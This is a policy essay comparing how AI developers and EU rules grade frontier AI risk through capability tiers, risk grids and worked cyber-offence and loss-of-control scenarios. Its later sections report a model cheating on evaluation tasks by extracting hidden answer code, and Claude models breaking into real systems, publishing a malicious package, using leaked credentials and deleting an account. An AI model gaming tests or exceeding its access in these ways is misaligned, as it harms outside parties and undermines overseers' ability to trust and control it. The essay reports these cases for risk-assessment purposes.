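Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, tied each capability level to required safeguards. GovAI notes that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't implement those safeguards in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace of AI development.

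The gap between the two is clearest for novel biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold is a model that lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. For such a model, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get around the safeguards reliably or cause catastrophic harm with a stolen model. OpenAI's Critical level for biology describes a broadly similar danger, but OpenAI says it would halt development until the safeguards exist. We therefore can't tell how either company will treat a model in its top tier for biology just from knowing that the tier exists.

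Anthropic has also stopped writing fixed lists of controls for future levels because it found them too rigid. It thinks a developer should instead make "a strong argument" that the risk is low, but admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. Checking whether a company has installed a control is much easier than judging whether its argument is strong.

Some thresholds are hard to define precisely, such as the one for AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the speedup and that the trend will probably lead to further acceleration.

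Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes training three times as efficient, so that the effective scale of training grows 9 times. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which gives

9 × 9 = 81 times

rather than 18 times. OpenAI has a pace test for its Critical level too, but it asks for a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. If progress tripled, it could pass Anthropic's test and fail OpenAI's. The baselines differ as well, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

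Anthropic can also cross its threshold before any of its models does. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November stating that Anthropic has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the company had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Anthropic promises an external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold, but it isn't obvious from the policy's wording whether a forecast about future models counts.

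### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards. In version 3.0, from September 2025, a model reached the levels for cyber-offence and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gave attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". This wording is closer to a definition of risk than OpenAI's. For AI research, one level covered substantially accelerating progress and another covered fully automating a research team's work at a similar cost.

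Google DeepMind looks for these levels with "early-warning evaluations". Google DeepMind (2025) also describes a broader assessment that ends in an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. In version 3.1 of its framework, the company added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, is positive about the new levels and a tougher security standard. It also reports that Google DeepMind merged its categories for misalignment and AI research. Its main criticism is that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

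### Where severity and probability come in

Severity already helps decide which capabilities get a tier. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the possible harm is severe, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. There must also be a plausible path from the model to the harm, similar to a product assessor's harm scenario, but OpenAI sets no minimum probability for that path. The harm must be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability.

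The measurement requirement is practical, since a company can't enforce a threshold it can't test. But it also means a serious danger can go without a tier because nobody has built a good test for it. Self-copying models are in roughly this position. OpenAI says it would start tracking them once it understands the threat well enough.

The threshold for severe harm also affects which risks are on the list. OpenAI removed persuasion because it didn't meet its own definition of severe harm. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules, covers "harmful manipulation". In that framework, severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The dollar threshold is at most a hundredth of the one in OpenAI's own definition.

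Under the AI Act, what counts as high-impact capabilities changes as the best models improve. The fixed comparison with 2021 tools avoids this weakness, because a model that gives novices meaningful help compared with those tools will still do so next year, even if stronger models appear.

Companies mostly consider probability after setting a model's tier, when they decide whether their safeguards are good enough. At that stage, OpenAI assesses how likely severe harm is under the planned form of release. Its High and Critical levels therefore grade something closer to hazard than risk. A product safety authority using this approach would sort ladders by height before considering how likely people were to fall.

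The advantage of this order is that a developer can't lower a model's level by promising an excellent filter, so a dangerous capability gets attention even if the filter later fails. The drawback is that two models at the same level can pose very different risks. Exposure doesn't change the level either, although OpenAI reopens its assessment if it plans to release a model's weights. The revised judgement would then appear in the safeguards report.

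Anthropic puts more of its reasoning about probability into its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. These reports cover the risk that remains after safeguards, but Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) states its main conclusions about misalignment in words, not numbers. It concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, each on different grounds, that such misalignment is only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

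Several independent pieces of moderate evidence can together support a strong conclusion. But a model that can hide its aims in one test may be able to hide them in another, so the pieces may not be independent. Without numbers, readers can't tell how much independence Anthropic assumed. The machinery studies also suggest that readers may disagree about what "unlikely" means.

### The EU code of practice

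The EU asks for both capability tiers and risk estimates. Independent experts wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to estimate the probability and severity of at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

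The code lets developers express these estimates as a score, a probability distribution or a risk matrix, in words or numbers. EU policy thus already allows developers to describe frontier AI risk with the kind of matrix that product assessors use.

Under the code, though, a developer normally uses tiers, which it defines by capability, to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It can add risk estimates or evidence about how a model tends to behave. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, the developer can use other criteria. It must also leave a safety margin, and it can go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.

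OpenAI follows this plan, with three tiers each for cyber-offence, weapons and loss of control. In cyber-offence, Tier 1 covers help with known methods, while Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the definitions of High and Critical. The loss-of-control tiers describe how well a model works alone and how well it avoids detection. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself.

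The cyber scale may already be too short. Its Tier 3 has the same wording as the Critical level that Astra reached in September, so Astra appears to have reached the top tier. Unless OpenAI has since added a tier, the scale has no higher one for a more capable model, just as the EU's injury scale has no level above 4.

OpenAI says it estimates severity and probability for three of the four risks, but the tiers contain no probabilities. Its description of how it accepts a risk includes evaluations, safety margins and a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", but no maximum level of risk. Two companies could therefore follow the same process and accept very different risks.

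### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue for stating the limit directly as a level of risk. For example, a risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Their main argument is that dangerous capabilities matter because they make harm more likely, so a capability threshold is only a substitute for a limit on the risk itself.

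The same risk threshold can require a stricter capability threshold for a model with published weights than for one offered through a monitored service. Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 1% chance per year that a model contributes to a cyberattack costing over $1 billion. If attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year through the monitored service, each attempt can have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If the developer publishes the weights and attempts rise to 20,000 a year, that limit drops to about 1 in 2 million.

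Nobody knows which test score corresponds to a 1 in 100,000 chance of success against real targets. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Risk estimates could inform decisions more directly if they became more reliable.

*Risk Tiers* (2025), a proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, would base tiers on expected harm, or probability multiplied by severity. This would put cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control on a common scale. Companies could also move a model to a lower tier by making it safer without making it less capable. But a single expected value doesn't distinguish frequent small harms from rare huge ones. A 1 in 100 chance of 100 deaths and a 1 in a million chance of a million deaths both give an expected harm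 of one death, yet a regulator may want much stronger safeguards against the second.

The usual objection to such proposals is that the estimates aren't yet good enough to base decisions on. Evidence on how closely assessors agree supports this objection. In the Delphi study, experts' estimates of catastrophic harm varied by more than their average. If each tier covered a tenfold range, two experts who gave the same model estimates of 1% and 50% would place it almost two tiers apart.

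Capability thresholds still depend on an estimate of risk, even if nobody wrote it down. Someone had to judge that automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets is dangerous enough for High, while slightly weaker abilities aren't. The advantage of a threshold is that a company makes this estimate once and reuses it, as product authorities do with a presumption of serious risk. If the company published the estimate, others could challenge it and see when new evidence called for a different threshold.

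### What outside graders found

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, which cover how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, and how they govern the process. In its 2025 assessment, scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best current practice on every criterion would score only 52%.

Every company could therefore improve its framework by copying from competitors, but almost half the marks are for things that no company yet does well. One of the most common gaps is a missing numerical limit on the risk a company will tolerate, and OpenAI's description of risk acceptance also lacks one.

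SaferAI's percentages grade what companies write, so a company could score poorly despite good practices or score well without following its own policy. The criteria come from established risk management in industries where failures can kill, and SaferAI has published its own AI framework along the same lines. A company that rejects that approach will score poorly. The 2025 scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite and Google DeepMind's version 3.1, so they don't cover all the policies now in force.

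### Developers that score their own models

A developer that gives its model a high score bears the consequences. For OpenAI, these included delayed training and a monitoring system that OpenAI estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. OpenAI's leadership can reject its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, although a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each risk report and then inform the board.

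OpenAI and Anthropic have each scored cautiously at least once, though the obvious worry is that companies will score too low. OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical before it was sure, and Anthropic declared its research threshold met based on a forecast. A high score can also help a company by advertising a powerful product. OpenAI introduced Astra as its most capable broadly deployed model and announced the Critical rating in the next sentence. These cases are weak evidence of honest scoring in general, since outsiders seldom see the cases where a company decided a model fell just short.

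Outsiders can't always tell who does the scoring, either. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute over a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to review its misalignment assessment, and included the review in its August risk report. The review could catch mistakes, but it isn't independent.

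Product manufacturers assess their own goods too. The difference is that others can check and dispute their assessments. A ladder maker that has reason to think its product is dangerous must tell the authorities, who can buy the same model, test it and reach a different risk level. Other countries can then dispute that result.

AI authorities are beginning to get powers like those of product safety authorities. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. But a model is harder to test than a product such as a ladder. The authority may need the developer's help to test a version that doesn't refuse requests, as well as specialists who could earn more at the companies they inspect.

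Company frameworks also allow exceptions based on rivals' models, whereas a ladder maker couldn't defend a weak rung by pointing to a competitor's. If a rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It has to say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. Anthropic also allows arguments about rivals' models, but its board and an independent trust must approve when these play a major part.

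The exception has some logic, because another dangerous model adds less risk if attackers can already download one. But every company can make the same argument while the total risk stays high. Anthropic partly deals with this by promising to report the absolute risk of its models even when it thinks their added risk is small.

American lawmakers are considering more outside control. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, with four co-sponsors from both parties. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the news site Transformer compares a revised version with two other proposals, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. All three would set up government evaluations and let officials block dangerous models, but none is law. A power to block sorts models into only two groups, those that can go on sale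 and those that can't, although a regulator could add graded tiers.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). These thresholds are essentially California's, and they cover only the severity of the harm. Officials would still have to judge its likelihood, which assessors disagree about most.

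## Scoring cyber-offence: a worked example

Officials who want to know how likely a model is to help cause a fatal cyberattack could start as product assessors do, with a harm scenario. Suppose an attacker uses a model to look for a flaw in an organisation's software, gets in through it, and reaches a critical service such as a hospital's computers. Someone dies as a result. That makes four steps, within the EU's limit of five, and a death is severity 4. The probabilities here are invented, like those for the weak ladder:

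| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| The attacker finds a usable flaw with the model's help | 1/5 |
| The attacker gets in | 1/10 |
| The attacker reaches and disrupts a critical service | 1/20 |
| Someone dies | 1/50 |
| Whole scenario | 1/50,000 |

On the European Commission's grid, that makes a single attempt a high risk.

This scenario is only one route to one kind of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that a single AI risk may consist of a family of interacting scenarios, and warns against settling too early on a simplified score. A full assessment would need many more scenarios, but one is enough to test the method.

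### A year of attempts

The grid uses the chance of harm over a product's whole lifetime, and one attempt is a tiny part of a model's lifetime. If we treat that lifetime as one year and assume that attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one death = 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)ⁿ

where n is the number of attempts. Suppose the developer offers the model only to customers it has checked, and attackers manage 100 attempts a year. The chance of a death is about 0.2%. If the developer releases the same model to the public and attempts rise to 10,000, the chance is about 18%.

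Both releases are rated serious, the top level, which starts at 1 in 10,000 for a fatal harm. They get the same score even though public release is about 90 times riskier. Six attempts a year are enough to make the risk serious, so restricting access would lower the score only if it kept nearly every attacker out.

### If every step is wrong by a factor of three

Nobody knows these probabilities to within a factor of three. The table repeats the calculation with every step three times less likely, and then three times more likely:

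| Estimates | One attempt | 100 attempts a year | 10,000 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step three times lower | 1 in 4 million: low | 1 in 40,500: high | 0.25%: serious |
| Original | 1 in 50,000: high | 0.2%: serious | 18%: serious |
| Each step three times higher | 1 in 617: serious | 15%: serious | Almost 100%: serious |

For a single attempt, the result can fall at any level from the lowest to the highest. The largest and smallest estimates differ by a factor of more than 6,500.

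That range assumes the assessor errs in the same direction at all four steps. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and four threefold errors typically make the total wrong by a factor of about nine. The error for AI probably falls between these two cases.

The order of the two releases is much more reliable than their levels. Public release scores as riskier in every row, because the same errors affect both columns. The order reverses only if one assessor scores the restricted model with the high estimates (15%) and another scores the public one with the low estimates (0.25%). A regulator comparing releases should therefore make everyone use the same estimates for the steps the releases share.

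It should also compare the expected number of fatal attacks, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance per attempt. That number is always 100 times higher for the public release. The chance of at least one death can't exceed 100%, so in the bottom row public release looks less than seven times riskier by that measure.

### What the model adds

Attackers broke into computers long before frontier AI, so some of this risk would exist without the model. The added harm is

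(attempts × chance × harm, with the model) − (attempts × chance × harm, without it)

Suppose that without the model, attackers would make 4,000 attempts a year instead of 10,000. They would also be half as likely to find a flaw and half as likely to get in, which lowers the chance of a fatal attack to 1 in 200,000 per attempt. The expected number of fatal attacks is 0.02 a year without the model and 0.2 with it, so the model adds 0.18.

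The EU grid rates the attackers as a serious risk even without the model, since 0.02 attacks a year means about a 2% chance of a death. A regulator therefore can't tell from a score for the total risk whether the model is the cause.

The answer also depends on what "without the model" means. If attackers can already download an equally good model, they would make the same attempts with the same success, so the total would still be 0.2 and the new release would add almost nothing. Assessors need to report the increase in harm over a world without AI as well as the increase over the tools already available, because a series of small increases can add up to a large one.

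### Which steps have data

The first two steps have the best evidence, because developers and governments test them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that frontier models are particularly good at finding flaws in software and writing malicious code. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, collect results from a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps:

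| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (with a smaller budget) | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Progress has been very fast, but ten runs are too few to give a precise success rate. The true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and from about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview, so the ranges overlap. Results also improve by up to 59% when the model can process ten times as much text, with no sign of levelling off, so a well-funded attacker may do better than these results. Newer models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, have since appeared.

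The number of real flaws disclosed each month rose similarly, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), as reported in Greig's *Google* (2026). In September, experts expected 96,000 new flaws by the end of the year, but the count had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026).

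More flaws needn't mean proportionally more attacks. Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, about two-thirds more per month than in 2025, when it counted 127 in the whole year. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) takes the figure in its title from the security firm VulnCheck, where a researcher thinks AI has so far helped people find flaws more than exploit them. But *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws AI discovers let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, and a low exploitation rate is less reassuring if the flaws are worse than usual.

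Published attack code is a worse guide to real attacks. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, a pace about 40% faster than in 2025. But VulnCheck most often rejected entries on the code-sharing site GitHub because they contained no exploit, and AI-written fakes were common for well-known flaws.

None of these counts gives a probability for a step in the scenario. Researchers can count the flaws that attackers exploited, but they would also need the number of failed attempts, which attackers don't publish. The counts also don't show how many victims each flaw led to.

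Data on losses are incomplete too. The FBI received 859,532 complaints about cybercrime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for worldwide harm, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Insurance claims could narrow that range, but Anterola and colleagues list them only as a source for a better version of their model. Claims would also measure financial losses and provide little evidence about deaths. The last step of the scenario, from a disrupted service to a death, therefore has the weakest evidence, even though it puts the harm at severity 4.

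### Models of AI-assisted attacks

Since 2025, researchers have tried to turn test results into estimates of real harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Analysts first estimate the risk without AI. They then ask experts how a given test score would change each part of that risk, and combine the answers in a simulation.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study that tried this for a single step, in which criminals create and install malicious software at a large company. Experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI. They raised it to 30–35% for the models of early 2025, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks they considered in a set of hacking puzzles. The experts disagreed widely, and the researchers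 dropped two of the seven for misunderstanding the question.

If the probability of success at one step in our scenario rose from 25% to 35%, the total would rise by a factor of 1.4. Even raising that probability to 100% would only quadruple the total. The number of attempts has no such ceiling, so exposure could matter more than skill once a model is reasonably good.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine complete scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model combines the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine. No single factor explained the increase across all the scenarios.

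The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where AI seemed to lower the risk. But nine human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which alone required 50 estimates from each of them per round. A language model simulating five experts produced the estimates for the other scenarios. The rationale it generated was that the AI of the time would cause skilled attackers extra trouble. Its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the average, so the apparent fall in risk may be partly an artefact.

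In the scenario that both humans and the language model assessed, their probability estimates differed by 6% on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, differed much more. Their estimates of the total increase in risk could differ more than tenfold, with the humans giving the higher figures. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help set priorities.

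The estimates also go out of date quickly. They were based on the assumption that the best model could solve 55% of the hacking puzzles. According to Anterola and colleagues, the best score was about 93% by July 2026, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks so that analysts can update estimates as evidence arrives. It applies the idea to phishing and also describes two cases that Anthropic investigated in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited skills used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the other, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. These cases show that AI-assisted attacks can succeed, but they can't be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed.

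### How access changes the estimate

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the model, so their results can't distinguish a restricted release from a public one. Anterola and colleagues try to fill this gap. They split the $500 billion baseline among ten kinds of attack, estimate what a model at the level of Mythos Preview adds to each, and multiply by a factor for how the developer releases it:

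| Release | Added harm a year | Range for different baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public online service | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Online service with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Checked customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |

Internal use adds less than $0.01 billion. The researchers chose the release factors themselves (downloadable weights, for instance, count double), so the ranking of the releases is an assumption of the model, not evidence that restricting access works. Anterola and colleagues make this fairly clear when they call the factors audit targets. The ranges cover only uncertainty about the baseline.

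The success rates are just as uncertain. The main estimate for attacks on large companies uses 60%, the share of simulated attacks that Mythos Preview completed. A second estimate, which multiplies the probabilities of the individual steps, is 8.4%, about a seventh as much. With the lower figure, the added harm from a public service would be about $52 billion instead of $67.9 billion.

The total could also be much too low, because it includes the higher success rates only for the extra attempts that AI makes possible. If established criminals used the same model and became equally successful, the six less sophisticated kinds of attack would add about $164 billion in harm.

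Restricting access may help less with the fatal scenario than with cybercrime in general. In the model, checks on customers remove 99.9% of the exposure from the least skilled attackers, but only 91% of the exposure from state-level attackers, who can pose as legitimate users. Attacks on critical services probably need fairly skilled attackers. With a 91% cut, 10,000 attempts would fall to 900, not 100. The yearly chance of a death would then be about 1.8%, which is ten times lower than under public release, rather than ninety times lower.

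### The same releases under three methods

The table compares four releases. The last column uses Anterola and colleagues' estimates, while the EU ratings use the probabilities from the fatal scenario. For the weakest model, each step is a third as likely. Anterola and colleagues propose the capability threshold as a minimum for the whole industry. A model crosses it when it first completes the 32-step attack.

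| Release | AI Act's high-risk uses | Capability threshold | EU risk grid | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no full completions, public | Not listed | Below | Serious | $49.9 billion |
| GPT-5.5 level, public | Not listed | Above | Serious | $55.9 billion |
| Mythos Preview level, public | Not listed | Above | Serious | $67.9 billion |
| Mythos Preview level, checked customers only | Not listed | Above | Serious | $0.32 billion |

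The fixed list doesn't separate the four releases, because none of its areas covers breaking into computers. The AI Act's rule on computing power could separate models that used different amounts in training, but it would treat the last two releases the same. The EU grid puts all four at the same level.

The capability threshold puts the restricted release in the stricter tier and the weakest public model in the looser one, although the public model's estimated harm is more than 150 times higher. Most of that harm comes from phishing and other common crimes, which don't require a model that can complete a whole network attack. Raising the completion rate from zero to two in ten attempts adds only 12% to the total estimated harm.

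The threshold can still be useful. Total cost is a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because millions of small frauds can cost more than one attack on a power grid. A regulator that cares most about rare disasters has good reason to watch for models that can attack a network unaided, and whether a model can do this is much easier to check than an estimate of harm in dollars.

But whether a model meets the threshold still depends on luck. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't decide the result, but with the exact method they use, a single success always meets that condition. A model can also miss the threshold by chance, since one that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs.

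A test result can trigger safeguards under a company's policy only if the policy sets a threshold for that risk. In April 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the same test but triggered no cyber safeguards under Anthropic's policy, because the policy had no cyber threshold.

*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post by SaferAI, points out that a capability threshold also implies a level of risk that the company accepts. In our scenario, a company that applies the same safeguards to a model whether there are 100 or 10,000 attempts a year accepts up to an 18% chance of a death. The company should know that figure, even if it can defend accepting it.

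### What defenders gain

A product's risk score leaves out its benefits. A ladder doesn't get a lower score for helping people clean their gutters. This omission is unusually important for cyber-offence, because the ability that helps an attacker find a flaw also helps the software's owner fix it.

Murray and colleagues leave out new defences, partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Anterola and colleagues also set the benefit to zero, then test what happens if defenders cancel part of the added harm from common crimes. Cancelling 75% of that harm would lower the total for a public service from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. Even if defenders cancelled all of it, about $18 billion would remain from more advanced attacks.

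This test probably understates what defenders could gain, because it counts only the attacks that AI added, and better software would also protect against attackers who don't use AI. If defensive use reduced the original $500 billion of harm by about 14%, it would offset all the harm the model adds. Nobody has shown that it does, but a reduction of that size doesn't seem far-fetched.

Finding a flaw helps only if people install the fix in time. Greig describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that an AI research agent found on its own. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more were doing so within a week. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI to study published fixes than to discover new flaws. A useful discovery can therefore help attackers against anyone who updates slowly.

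Abdullahi argues that severity scores aren't enough for security teams to decide which of thousands of flaws to fix first. The teams also need to know whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, how exposed their own systems are and what an attack would do to the business. Regulators who sort models have much the same problem when every model gets the top severity.

Suppose public release let defenders fix enough flaws to halve an attacker's chance of finding one. The expected number of fatal attacks would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 a year, still 50 times the 0.002 expected under restricted access. A developer can sometimes help defenders while limiting attackers by giving defenders early access and releasing the model more widely once they have fixed the worst flaws.

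An assessor could record the defensive benefit as a separate estimate, supported by evidence such as how many flaws owners fixed before anyone exploited them. Subtracting it from the risk score would hide who gains and who loses. For example, a bank with a large security team may benefit from a release that puts a small hospital running old software in more danger.

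## Scoring autonomy and loss of control

The cyber-offence scenario starts with an attacker who picks a target. In a loss-of-control scenario, the model itself does the damage, often while working on a task someone gave it, and the people in charge don't stop it in time.

Assessors need to score a model's autonomy, meaning its ability to carry out long tasks without human direction, separately from its tendency to act against instructions. Autonomy makes that tendency more dangerous but isn't evidence of it. A model might work alone for a week without leaving its task, and a weaker model that ignores its instructions every day might achieve very little.

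One test can provide evidence about both a model's capabilities and its tendencies, which makes the result hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The cheating was evidence about the model's tendencies, but it left METR unsure how capable the model was.

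### Where the EU method stops

Suppose a model takes a harmful action during unsupervised work, gets into outside systems and keeps running there until people die. The severity is 4 whether it kills one person or everyone, so the risk level depends entirely on the probability.

Assessors' estimates for the coming year might run from just over one in a million to one in ten, which on the EU grid means anything from medium to serious risk. Averaging the estimates doesn't help much. If a regulator gives the one-in-ten estimate only a 1 in 500 chance of being right, that alone adds 1 in 5,000 to the average, enough to make the risk serious.

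We have no accident record from which to estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If we count four years of AI agents without one, we can rule out only a yearly chance above about 53%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, even assuming the models stay the same.

### Which measure informs which step

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the problem into three parts. Alignment covers what a model tends to do, and control covers whether it could do serious harm without anyone catching it. The third part is how much AI speeds up the developer's own research. With a few additions, these parts fit a harm scenario quite well:

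| Part of the score | Possible evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes a harmful action | Alignment evaluations | How often real work creates the same conditions |
| It can reach real systems | Checks of its network access and permissions | Access that nobody knows about |
| Nobody stops it | Tests of monitors on past incidents | Behaviour that the monitors' designers didn't expect |
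| It works alone long enough to do lasting damage | Length of the tasks it completes | Performance against people who resist |
| People die | None | No comparable cases |
| How soon the score goes out of date | Tests of AI research ability, and the pace of research | Evidence that companies keep secret |

The best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in human expert hours, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

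Turning a horizon into the probability of a step is risky. METR got three very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted the cheating. The last column below is a rough calculation of the chance that the model completes 100 hours of work, if it is equally likely to fail in every hour:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% horizon | Chance of completing 100 hours of work |
|---|---|---|
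| As failure | 11.3 hours | 0.2% |
| Left out | 71 hours | 38% |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Over 77% |

The highest chance is more than 350 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the three horizons robust. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for a test of honest work. For a loss-of-control scenario, counting it as success may be more accurate, because a model that is already breaking rules wouldn't avoid shortcuts. But finding a bug in a test is easier than staying hidden on someone else's network.

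Despite a poor measurement of one step, METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied partly on other benchmark results and on the long-term trend.

Tests of research ability give more mixed results than time horizons. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore be very good at tasks with a checkable answer but poor at choosing what to work on.

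These tests are more useful for estimating how long a score stays valid than for estimating the chance of harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. A score that used to stay valid for six months would now last three, or between two and about four and a half across the range. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

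### Four tests that reached real systems

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. An assessor who trusted the setup would have scored the models' exposure to real systems as zero. Because the method multiplies the steps together, the overall risk score would also have been zero, however reckless the models were.

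In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because the names were nearly identical. The model downloaded user data and deleted an account.

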